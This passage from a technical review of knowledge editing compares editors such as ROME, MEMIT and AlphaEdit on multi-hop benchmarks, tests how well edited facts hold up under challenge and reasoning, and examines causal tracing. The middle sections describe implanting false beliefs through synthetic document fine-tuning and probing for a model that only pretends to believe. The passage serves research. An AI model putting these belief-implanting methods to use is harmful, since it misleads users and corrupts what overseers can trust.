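Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) came to a less hopeful conclusion about model size in *Propagation and Pitfalls*. Their benchmark, ReCoE, has 5,037 questions that require comparing, sorting, counting or simple arithmetic. One question is whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins have won more Stanley Cups. The edits swap the two ice hockey teams' records, so the answer should change from Chicago to Pittsburgh. The score is the share of originally correct answers that change to the correct new answer.

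They used Tülu, a family of Llama models trained to follow instructions, in three sizes. Stating the facts in the prompt served as an informal upper bound on what editing could achieve. The two weight editors were MEMIT and QLoRA, a version of LoRA fine-tuning that saves memory by compressing the model. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the average scores over six question types were:

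| Method (%) | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context editing | 31.3 | 44.7 | 54.8 |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 14.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT | 2.8 | 5.5 | not run |

In-context editing improved steeply with model size, while fine-tuning did not. MEMIT needed too much memory to run on the 33B model. Hua and colleagues conclude that a larger model has no inherent advantage when new facts have to be stored in its weights.

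The averages hide a complication. One of the six types, comparison questions, often offers a choice of two answers, as the hockey question does. A model that has merely become unsure of the old answer will then flip to the new one about half the time. Fine-tuning scored 51.0% on these questions at 7B, 30.8% at 13B and 24.9% at 33B, while none of its other scores exceeded 17%. Leaving comparison questions out changes the picture:

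| Method, other five question types (%) | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context editing | 26.8 | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 6.6 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| MEMIT | 2.6 | 2.9 | not run |

Fine-tuning now improves a little with size, and MEMIT's apparent gain from 7B to 13B almost disappears.

Hua and colleagues split success into two steps, recalling the edited facts and then reasoning correctly from them. In-context editing gives the model the edited facts, so its score is a fair estimate of how well the model reasons from them. Dividing the fine-tuning score by this score gives a rough estimate of how often the fine-tuned model recalls the facts: 25% at 7B, 19% at 13B and 20% at 33B. On this estimate, larger models reason better from an edited fact once they have recalled it, but they recall it no more often. The division assumes that fine-tuning leaves the model's reasoning intact,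 which seems about right, because the share of coherent written reasoning only fell from 87.4% to 81.4% at 7B and from 89.7% to 86.8% at 13B.

After fine-tuning, the models generally assigned higher probability to the new statements than to the old ones. Yet their written reasoning tended to include facts that were on the right subject but inconsistent with the edits. Hua and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the sentences without being able to use them in another context.

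MEMIT scored low because its edits damaged the models. Coherent reasoning fell to about 15% at both sizes, too low for a test of consequences to mean much. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's facts, which often have long subjects and vague relations that do not fit MEMIT's triples. The number of edits could also have caused the damage, since they chose MEMIT for its ability to insert many facts at once.

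Much of the disagreement between ReCoE and RippleEdits comes from what each study counts. Both score only questions that the model could handle before the edit, but ReCoE includes failed edits and RippleEdits excludes them. RippleEdits also tests one edit at a time, while a typical sorting question in ReCoE depends on about six edited statements. The number of statements can't be the whole explanation, because ReCoE's aggregation questions, which ask for a sum, involve about one edited statement each, and fine-tuning still scored only 4% to 5% on them.

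The results are compatible if larger models are better at reasoning from a new fact but no better at retrieving it from edited weights. The rise in ROME's RippleEdits score with model size would then come mostly from better reasoning, since the filter has already removed edits that the model can't recall when asked directly. Cohen and colleagues ran the closest test of this explanation by applying ROME to three sizes of GPT-2, but the largest has only 1.5 billion parameters, and the average score does not separate recall from reasoning. ReCoE covers larger models of one family, but it has no results from a locate-then-edit method that left those models working.

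### MQuAKE and its faulty questions

*MQuAKE* (2023) is the most widely used multi-hop benchmark for editing, with questions that chain two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. In the benchmark's best-known result, GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.6% after ROME edits.

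Later work found many errors in the dataset. Researchers often apply the edits for all 3,000 questions in a popular subset at once, and an edit meant for one question can then change the right answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that this makes 998 of the 3,000 listed answers wrong. A few edits also contradict each other, such as one that changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo and another that changes it to Fiat.

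*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a fuller audit. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, every wording of the question leaves out a step. One case should be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings are about Mohler's own religion. If an edit changes the employer, no model can work out the expected answer from the question. The audit also found that editing just 100 cases changes the correct answers to 2,013 of the unedited ones. This last problem did not affect most earlier papers because they scored only the edited cases, but their results therefore could not show whether a method spoiled the answers to other questions.

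These errors probably don't overturn the result for ROME. Questions conflict only when researchers apply the edits for several of them together, and ROME writes one fact at a time. Questions with missing steps make up 22% of the smaller version of the dataset and 31% of the full one. Even if ROME failed all of them, its score on the remaining questions would be about 11% at most, far below 43.4%.

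The errors matter more for methods that work well. Zhong and colleagues used Vicuna-7B to test two methods that store edits outside the weights and look them up when answering. MeLLo, which stores the edits as sentences, scored 14.4% on the original questions and 14.6% on the corrected ones. GWalk, their own method, stores the edits as a graph and follows it one relation at a time. Its score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. This many wrong answers in a benchmark limit the highest possible score, which affects better models and methods most, so they could hide part of any improvement with model size.

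The corrected versions differ in what they fix. *DeepEdit* removed the 998 cases. MQuAKE's creators released a second version that resolves the conflicts among edited cases but keeps the incomplete questions. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions with Llama-3.1-405B, and their software hides conflicting edits separately for each question. Edits can't be hidden once they are in a model's weights, so Zhong and colleagues also made a smaller set of 6,334 cases for methods that edit weights. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so how model size affects performance on the corrected questions is unknown.

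### Where the model looks up the second fact

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, offer an explanation for failures like ROME's. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

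The word "Spain" does not appear in the second question, so the model has to infer it. To see where this happens in GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words score highest. At the last token of a two-hop question, the intermediate subject (Spain) was strongest in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer (Madrid) in layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain directly, the subject showed no such peak before the answer emerged.

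They then removed the signal for the intermediate subject at the last token. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the final answer less probable, while removing the signal for an unrelated word had no visible effect. A similar test on the MLPs pointed to layers 17 to 21.

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J no later than layer 8, using the last token of a named subject. In the Picasso question, the model looks up Spain's capital at least nine layers later and at a different token. On this account, the later layers still hold the old fact, and the lookup never uses the edit.

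The test on the MLPs provides weaker evidence than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues altered an MLP's output and measured the answer's probability from that same output. "Spain" and "Madrid" probably have similar vectors, so removing one could weaken the other even if the MLP had retrieved nothing. Removing an unrelated word as a control does not rule this out.

Results from RippleEdits also fit the explanation poorly. If it were right, an edit should work when the edited fact comes first in the chain, because the question then names the subject, and fail when it comes second. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% with the edited fact first and 37.7% with it second, and MEMIT scored 35.3% and 39.1%. The explanation also implies that when an edited model fails, it should give the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures for each model, the old answer accounted for only 20% to 27% of ROME's errors.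 The rest were evasions, wrong objects or irrelevant text. However, these failures came from all the tests, and the old answer may be more common in the cases Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) edits GPT-J at various layers and reports separate scores for 240 questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. It also tests each hop on its own, to distinguish a failed edit from a failure to chain the facts.

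Zhang and colleagues built an editor, IFMET, based on their explanation. It first makes an ordinary edit in the early layers. It then adds a hop before the edited fact, turning "The capital of Spain is" into a two-hop prompt like the one about Picasso, and uses that prompt to edit the later layers too. They report that this significantly improves multi-hop accuracy. PropMEND, the hypernetwork editor trained on questions about an edit's consequences, is designed for the same purpose but doesn't require knowing where the lookup happens.

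Zhang and colleagues traced the lookup only in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. An 80-layer model might look up the second fact at the same relative depth, or it might have enough layers to repeat the lookup at several depths. Either way, IFMET would need a new search for the right layers, and repeated lookups would make its later edit less reliable.

### Repeating the new object

Some edited models make the opposite mistake and give the new object when the correct answer is something else. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. When asked which famous food comes from the city where he was born, the model should say "cheesesteak", but an overfitted model says "Philadelphia".

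On multi-hop questions, models gave the edit's new object a higher probability than the right answer in 30% to 44% of cases after ROME edits, compared with 5% to 14% before editing. This error was more common on questions about the same subject as the edit. For example, after an edit to Microsoft's founder, a model might give the new founder's name when asked what year the company was founded. With MEMIT, the error occurred on 70% to 75% of such questions in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and on 89% in Qwen1.5-0.5B.

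This could distort the RippleEdits comparison. An overfitted model tends to answer with the new object, which is correct when the edited fact comes second in the chain but wrong when it comes first. Such accidental correct answers may be why ROME and MEMIT did not do worse with the edited fact second.

Part of the overfitting comes from the large step size that later editors copied from ROME and MEMIT. During the search for the new value, large steps make the vector abnormally long, and the program then forcibly shrinks it. Ye and colleagues cut MEMIT's step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and raised the step limit from 25 to 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced overfitting more than MEMIT-LTI did, a variant with three extra constraints designed for that purpose.

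The same edited models do much better in an ordinary chat. Ye and colleagues put the multi-hop questions to them in the normal chat format, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored from 0 to 100 how well each answer followed from the edited fact:

| Editor | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
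| ROME | 49.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 57.6 | 52.0 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 43.0 |

These are average marks, not shares of correct answers. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 57% of the answers got full marks and 24% got zero, so most answers either used the new fact properly or didn't use it at all.

The likely reason is that chat models write out the intermediate step. Among the correct answers from the edited Qwen3.5-9B, 81% first stated the edited fact and then reasoned from it. Once the model has written "Philadelphia", the rest is a one-hop question about a city named in the text. This avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues describe, because the model no longer has to find the edited fact in its later layers. ReCoE's results also fit this explanation, since writing out the reasoning raised the fine-tuning score at every size.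 It didn't help MEMIT in ReCoE, but there MEMIT's edits had left the models incoherent, whereas Ye and colleagues tested one edit at a time.

The scoring was generous in places. The judge rewarded answers for using the new fact and deducted only one point out of five for a mild further error. One published success is an edit that changes an official language from English to German, followed by a question about which language family it belongs to. Both languages are Germanic, so the answer would be the same without the edit. Ye and colleagues also did not score the plain-text answers in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the chat format.

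Ye and colleagues link the higher scores to the models' general ability, which they rank from weakest to strongest as 0.5B, Llama, Mistral and Qwen3.5. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker. ROME's score rose by 16 points from the smallest model to the largest, which has 18 times as many parameters, but Mistral-7B beat the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B by almost 10 points. The two Qwen models are also several generations apart, and newer chat models have had much more training in step-by-step reasoning. Even the 0.5B model scored about 50 with ROME, so an edited model does not need to be large to use a new fact in a further reasoning step.

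## Whether a model holds to an edited fact when it is challenged

Ye and colleagues found that edited chat models often work out a consequence of a new fact by first writing the fact down. But reasoning also gives a model more chances to detect a conflict between the edited fact and its other knowledge. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still associates the tower with the Seine and the 1889 world's fair. It may revert to answering "Paris" if a user asks whether it is sure, or if it reasons for long enough.

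In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as the degree to which an edited fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. When a fact is deep in this sense, the model uses it in tasks only indirectly related to it, keeps to it under scrutiny and direct challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. These criteria concern behaviour and internal vectors, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a model can believe things as people do.

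### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts in four groups, from the most plausible to the least:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
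| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact comes with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods.

For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the team kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, the team split the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject, an old object and a new object.

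The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on text that treats the fact as true. A language model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. At about 500 tokens each, these total 20 million tokens per fact, whereas a ROME edit needs one sentence. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document, because otherwise the model tended to mention the fact in unrelated conversations.

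### Distant uses, challenges and internal vectors

One of the false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how far it spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped unclear answers. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the false facts, while models that had them in their prompt or training documents mostly did, though less reliably when the facts were egregious.

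When challenged, models fine-tuned on documents held to false facts better than prompted models did. In one challenge, the model was told that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it was asked to find the errors in a text based on the false fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave the fact up, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed. Models fine-tuned on documents held to most facts outside the egregious group and often argued back with details from their training documents.

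A model can still pass one test of an edit and fail another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, on 200 true and false statements. After both prompting and fine-tuning on documents, the probe classed most of the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. But prompted models often dropped the implanted fact when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a fact is deeply implanted.

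A stricter probe looked for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. The test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The probe detected most of the false ones. But with document fine-tuning, it missed all the false facts about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents use more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of those words, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact.

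It is also hard to rule out that a model is only pretending to believe an edited fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that document fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, since the model could be playing a role or holding to the fact only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with one told to pretend that the fact was true. The model told to pretend gave the false answer to direct questions but did poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning, so document fine-tuning seems to do more than teach a role.

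In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models gave the implanted belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in other tasks. Dropping the tag and the web pages fixed this. Slocum and colleagues had added both to stop models from mentioning the fact too often.

### What the paper finds about model size

Slocum and colleagues compared model sizes only for document fine-tuning. They implanted six false facts in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models held them at least as strongly as smaller ones. Scores on open questions were near the maximum at every size. Scores rose with size on multiple-choice questions and on a test in which the model sees both versions of the world and has to pick the real one.

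Llama 3 70B scored highest, but the team had developed the method on that model, which may have raised its score. The trends come from direct questions and comparisons, not debates. AlphaEdit's poor results come from a 70B model, with no smaller model for comparison, so they can't show whether its edits become shallower as models grow.

A smaller model can also keep to an edited fact when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used Qwen3-8B and 10,000 documents per fact. In their challenge, a user asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative sources disagree. Fine-tuning on documents about the individual fact held up better than prompting, and better than their own method of training one model to accept any fact placed in a special part of the prompt.

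They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's middle layers. These words appeared when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but not when a fine-tuned model processed the fact it had learned. Fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, although its scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed.

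### Why some facts are harder to implant

A fact is harder to implant if the model gave it a low probability before editing. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability for each false answer, and it explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests.

Pretraining text contains much more support for basic knowledge than for a golfer's decision in 2022, so overriding basic knowledge takes more documents. Models came to believe plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious facts kept rising with more. The variety of documents also mattered. With the same amount of training, belief in one egregious fact was 80% when the team used 40,000 different documents and 50% when it repeated 2,000.

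Basic facts also have many consequences, which the model still knows after an edit. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, planets could not keep stable orbits. A model that reasons from first principles will eventually reach a consequence that contradicts the edit, whereas little else depends on whether Dustin Johnson changed tours.

The team put a notice on every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Models still absorbed the plausible facts about as well as they did without the notice, but absorbed the egregious ones less well. The warning apparently matters only when the model's existing knowledge already gives strong reason to doubt the claim.

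### Whether the test is fair to AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues built AlphaEdit to change single triples, so using it on a description several paragraphs long may test something else. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment. If the sentence names the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment, the key that AlphaEdit takes from the subject's last token also encodes the extra wording. Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

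Ren and colleagues found the same weakness on ELKEN, a dataset of events that each involve several people, places and attributes. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit did much worse on these events than on triples. This weakness therefore probably explains part of AlphaEdit's failure on the 70B model.

That explanation can't account for every case, because edits to ordinary triples also fail when the model is challenged. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a model that correctly names the new US president after an edit but returns to the old answer if the prompt also contains the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

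*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trained prompts to bring back the facts that editing had replaced. These prompts recovered 80% of the facts held out from that training, across three models and five editing methods. They were vectors, which no user could type, but prompts made of ordinary text recovered 49%.

### When the edited model reasons first

The clearest test on single triples comes from Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They edited Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Their FictBio dataset has 38 realistic updates, such as a new head of government with an invented name. They also used 341 counterfactual edits from MQuAKE, after removing illogical ones. They made all the edits in a dataset together and asked for each new fact directly, with and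 without step-by-step reasoning:

| Edit success (%) | Qwen3-32B, answer only | Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | Llama 3.1-70B, answer only | Llama 3.1-70B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, FictBio | 90.3 | 5.3 | 91.2 | 28.9 |
| MEMIT, FictBio | 91.2 | 9.6 | 89.5 | 36.8 |
| AlphaEdit, FictBio | 96.5 | 17.5 | 98.2 | 49.1 |
| Fine-tuning, FictBio | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME, MQuAKE | 78.0 | 24.7 | 88.4 | 48.3 |
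| MEMIT, MQuAKE | 93.2 | 28.9 | 91.8 | 53.8 |
| AlphaEdit, MQuAKE | 97.6 | 35.5 | 98.0 | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuning, MQuAKE | 100 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 |

AlphaEdit's edits to the triples almost always succeeded when the model answered without reasoning, but most of them failed when Qwen3-32B reasoned. The same model still got 92.1% of FictBio's specificity questions right when it reasoned, so general damage isn't the cause. Weak generalization to paraphrases explains some of the loss. Even without reasoning, AlphaEdit's success on reworded FictBio questions was only 63.2%, and a long passage of reasoning changes the context much more than rewording does.

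In one example, an edit changed Estonia's head of state to Marek Lepp, an invented person. When asked who leads the home country of Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president, the model identified the country as Estonia but then named the real president, Alar Karis. Questions about office holders may make this error more likely, because the model tends to list the people who have held the post. This could explain why AlphaEdit did worse on FictBio's realistic updates than on MQuAKE's strange ones.

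Fine-tuning's high scores are less impressive than they look, because Gao and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models often gave the memorized answer without reasoning first. On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored only 27.1% in reasoning mode.

Their own method presents each fact in a short news story and uses questions that require the fact. It trains the model to reproduce the responses of an unedited copy that can read the story. After training on only the copy's final answers, edit success on MQuAKE was 98.6% without reasoning and 72.3% when the model reasoned first. In one failure, the model recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional and reverted to its original knowledge. Training on the copy's full reasoning raised success with reasoning to 97.9%.

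The story was essential. When a bare statement of the fact replaced it, the version trained on full reasoning scored 2.2% on MQuAKE and 10.5% on FictBio. The copy's reasoning had treated the bare statement as something the user wanted it to go along with, and the edited model learned to treat the fact the same way. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend. The model stopped giving the false fact once they removed the instruction.

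Results from 8-billion-parameter models show the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 69% edit success after sequential AlphaEdit edits on zsRE. When Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with the same architecture, edit success was only 46.0%. Paraphrase generalization was 55.5% in the ordinary model and 35.0% in the reasoning model. The reasoning model's scores are consistent with it having received only about 100 edits, far fewer than the other model, so the real gap may be larger. In the cases Ren and colleagues examined, the edited model often produced the right next token but then returned to outdated knowledge as it reasoned.

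In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images and writes its reasoning in a fixed format before it answers. After fine-tuning, none of its outputs kept that format, although the edits scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing. In-context editing mostly preserved the format, but the model often rejected a new fact that contradicted the picture. On new photos of the edited subject, success was 57.2% when the picture and the fact were compatible and 10.8% when they conflicted. The contradicting picture was in the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence about facts stored in the weights.

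### Whether longer reasoning or a larger model brings the old fact back

Reasoning does not undo every kind of edit. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B by document fine-tuning, then had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions. More reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Gao and colleagues saw most AlphaEdit edits disappear in the same model, so how a fact is added to the weights probably matters more than the model's ability to reason. However, beyond 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, and a model trained to question its own beliefs might reject more of the implanted facts.

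Gao and colleagues found that the larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, kept more of its edits, the opposite of what we would expect if size helped a model recover old facts. But Llama 3.1-70B isn't a reasoning model, and they attribute its smaller losses to its shorter reasoning. For document fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on and off, and found no sign that larger models returned to the truth more often. No one has yet run this comparison for ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

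## Whether larger models store facts more diffusely

When an edited model goes back to its old answer, the edit must have left some route to that answer intact. Larger models might have more such routes if they store facts more diffusely. But a model could store a fact "diffusely" in at least four ways, and not all of them would make editing harder.

### Four meanings of "diffuse"

| Meaning | How the model would hold "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | What to expect from an edit to one MLP layer |
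|---|---|---|
| More layers | Several layers each add part of the answer, and the model needs most of them | The edit must outweigh what the other layers add |
| More neurons | Within one layer, many entries of the key take part | No extra difficulty for ROME |
| Attention as well as MLPs | Attention weights supply part of the answer | The old answer may return in prompts that rely more on attention |
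| Redundant copies | Two or more sets of layers can each supply the answer alone | The old answer may return in prompts that use another copy |

The first and last meanings are easy to confuse because both put the fact in several places. In an invented example, a model needs at least 5 points for "Paris" to output it. If three layers add 2 points each, disabling any one of them leaves 4 points, and the answer is lost. If three layers add 6 points each, the model still outputs "Paris" with two of them disabled. An edit that makes one layer add 30 points to "Rome" will change the answer in both models, even if that layer never contributed to "Paris".

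A neuron here is one entry of the key. ROME computes its update from the whole key, so a key with a thousand active entries is no harder to edit than one with ten. Spreading a fact over many neurons would be a problem only for an editor that changes a few hand-picked neurons. None of the studies below counts the neurons per fact in models of different sizes.

Superposition concerns the overlap between different facts, which is separate from how widely each fact is spread. A model could store a fact in a single layer under a key that overlaps with hundreds of others. Hu and colleagues found that overlap shrinks in larger models, but we can't infer from this how many places each fact occupies.

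### How causal tracing works

Much of the evidence about where models store facts comes from causal tracing, the method used to choose which layer ROME edits. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

The clean run records every internal state and the probability of "Paris". The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors that enter the first layer for "The Eiffel Tower", so the model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls. The third run repeats the corrupted one with the same noise, but puts back a single state from the clean run and lets the later layers continue from there. If "Paris" recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Two differences summarize the result:

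$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one full hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

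To test whether this effect came from MLPs or attention, they restored the output of one MLP or one attention component at a time. That had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten consecutive layers instead. At the last subject token, ten MLPs together recovered up to 6.6 points, while ten attention components recovered only 1.6. Even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, no single MLP layer supplied much of the typical fact. The tracing results that led to single-layer editing are therefore also evidence that facts are spread over several layers.

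Some of the apparent spread comes from averaging over facts that peak in different places. The best fixed position for the ten-layer run recovered about 35% of the lost probability. When Meng and colleagues picked the best position separately for each fact, the run recovered about 82%. Picking the maximum for each fact inflates the second figure, but facts clearly differ. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word.

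Tracing finds states that carry information about a fact, but it doesn't directly show which weights store the fact. A restored state might contain "Paris", or it might only identify the subject clearly enough for a later layer to look up the city. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that the lookup happens in the MLPs above them. Holding attention in its corrupted condition made no such difference.

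### Traces from 334 million to 20 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In every model, MLPs in the early to middle layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, although the peak layer varied. This is evidence against facts becoming much more diffuse with size, since the effect should then have faded in the 20B model.

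Some effects were stronger in GPT-NeoX. Restoring a state before the last subject token, which had little effect in smaller models, made the right answer less likely. Attention components with strong effects also appeared in earlier layers.

Attention in the first few layers mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have fewer layers, so they have to gather the subject's name in only one or two of them. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-NeoX has 44 layers, nearly as many as GPT-2 XL's 48 and far more than GPT-2 Medium's 24. A likelier cause is that both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX run attention and the MLP in parallel.

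Meng and colleagues plotted the traces but did not calculate how wide the peaks were. Widths are also hard to compare across models, because the fixed ten-layer window covers 42% of the layers in GPT-2 Medium, 36% in GPT-J and 23% in GPT-NeoX, which would make the same true spread look different in each.

How sharp a peak looks also depends on the details of the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with another real one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced subject. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike any in its training, though they don't claim that results based on noise are wrong.

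Restoring layers together also exaggerates the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers at once with the sum of the effects of restoring them individually. The joint effect was 1.4 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may perform one function together, which would mean that function really is spread across them, or restoring a whole block may simply keep corrupted information out.

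How much the last subject token stands out also depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject and measured the probability of the right answer, the last subject token had 4.3 times the effect of the middle subject tokens. The ratio was only 1.2 when they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the two candidate answers. Their largest model was GPT-J, so nobody knows whether the choice of noise or measure matters more at 20 billion parameters.

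### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction separately on each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact with a window of five MLP layers, then edited it with ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

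For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet at ROME's default layer, the average edit achieved 99% of the possible rise. Edit success at that layer had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

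| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A ceiling on the scores probably explains part of this result. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The high figure for the choice of layer must therefore come largely from ROME's failures at the last layer.

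Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in these tasks. This left more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, for another way of locating facts, and for paraphrase generalization and specificity.

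Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Tracing can therefore correctly show that early and middle MLPs are important on average without identifying the best layer for a particular edit. Hase and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

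### Why an edit can work where the fact was not

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how ROME can succeed in a layer that wasn't involved in recalling the original fact. By the middle layers, the residual stream at the last subject token carries information about the Eiffel Tower, and every MLP there receives it. The MLP's key is therefore different for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, even if the difference doesn't affect W_proj's output. W_proj can also write almost any vector into the residual stream, given a suitable input. A rank-one edit only has to map the existing key to an output that later layers can use.

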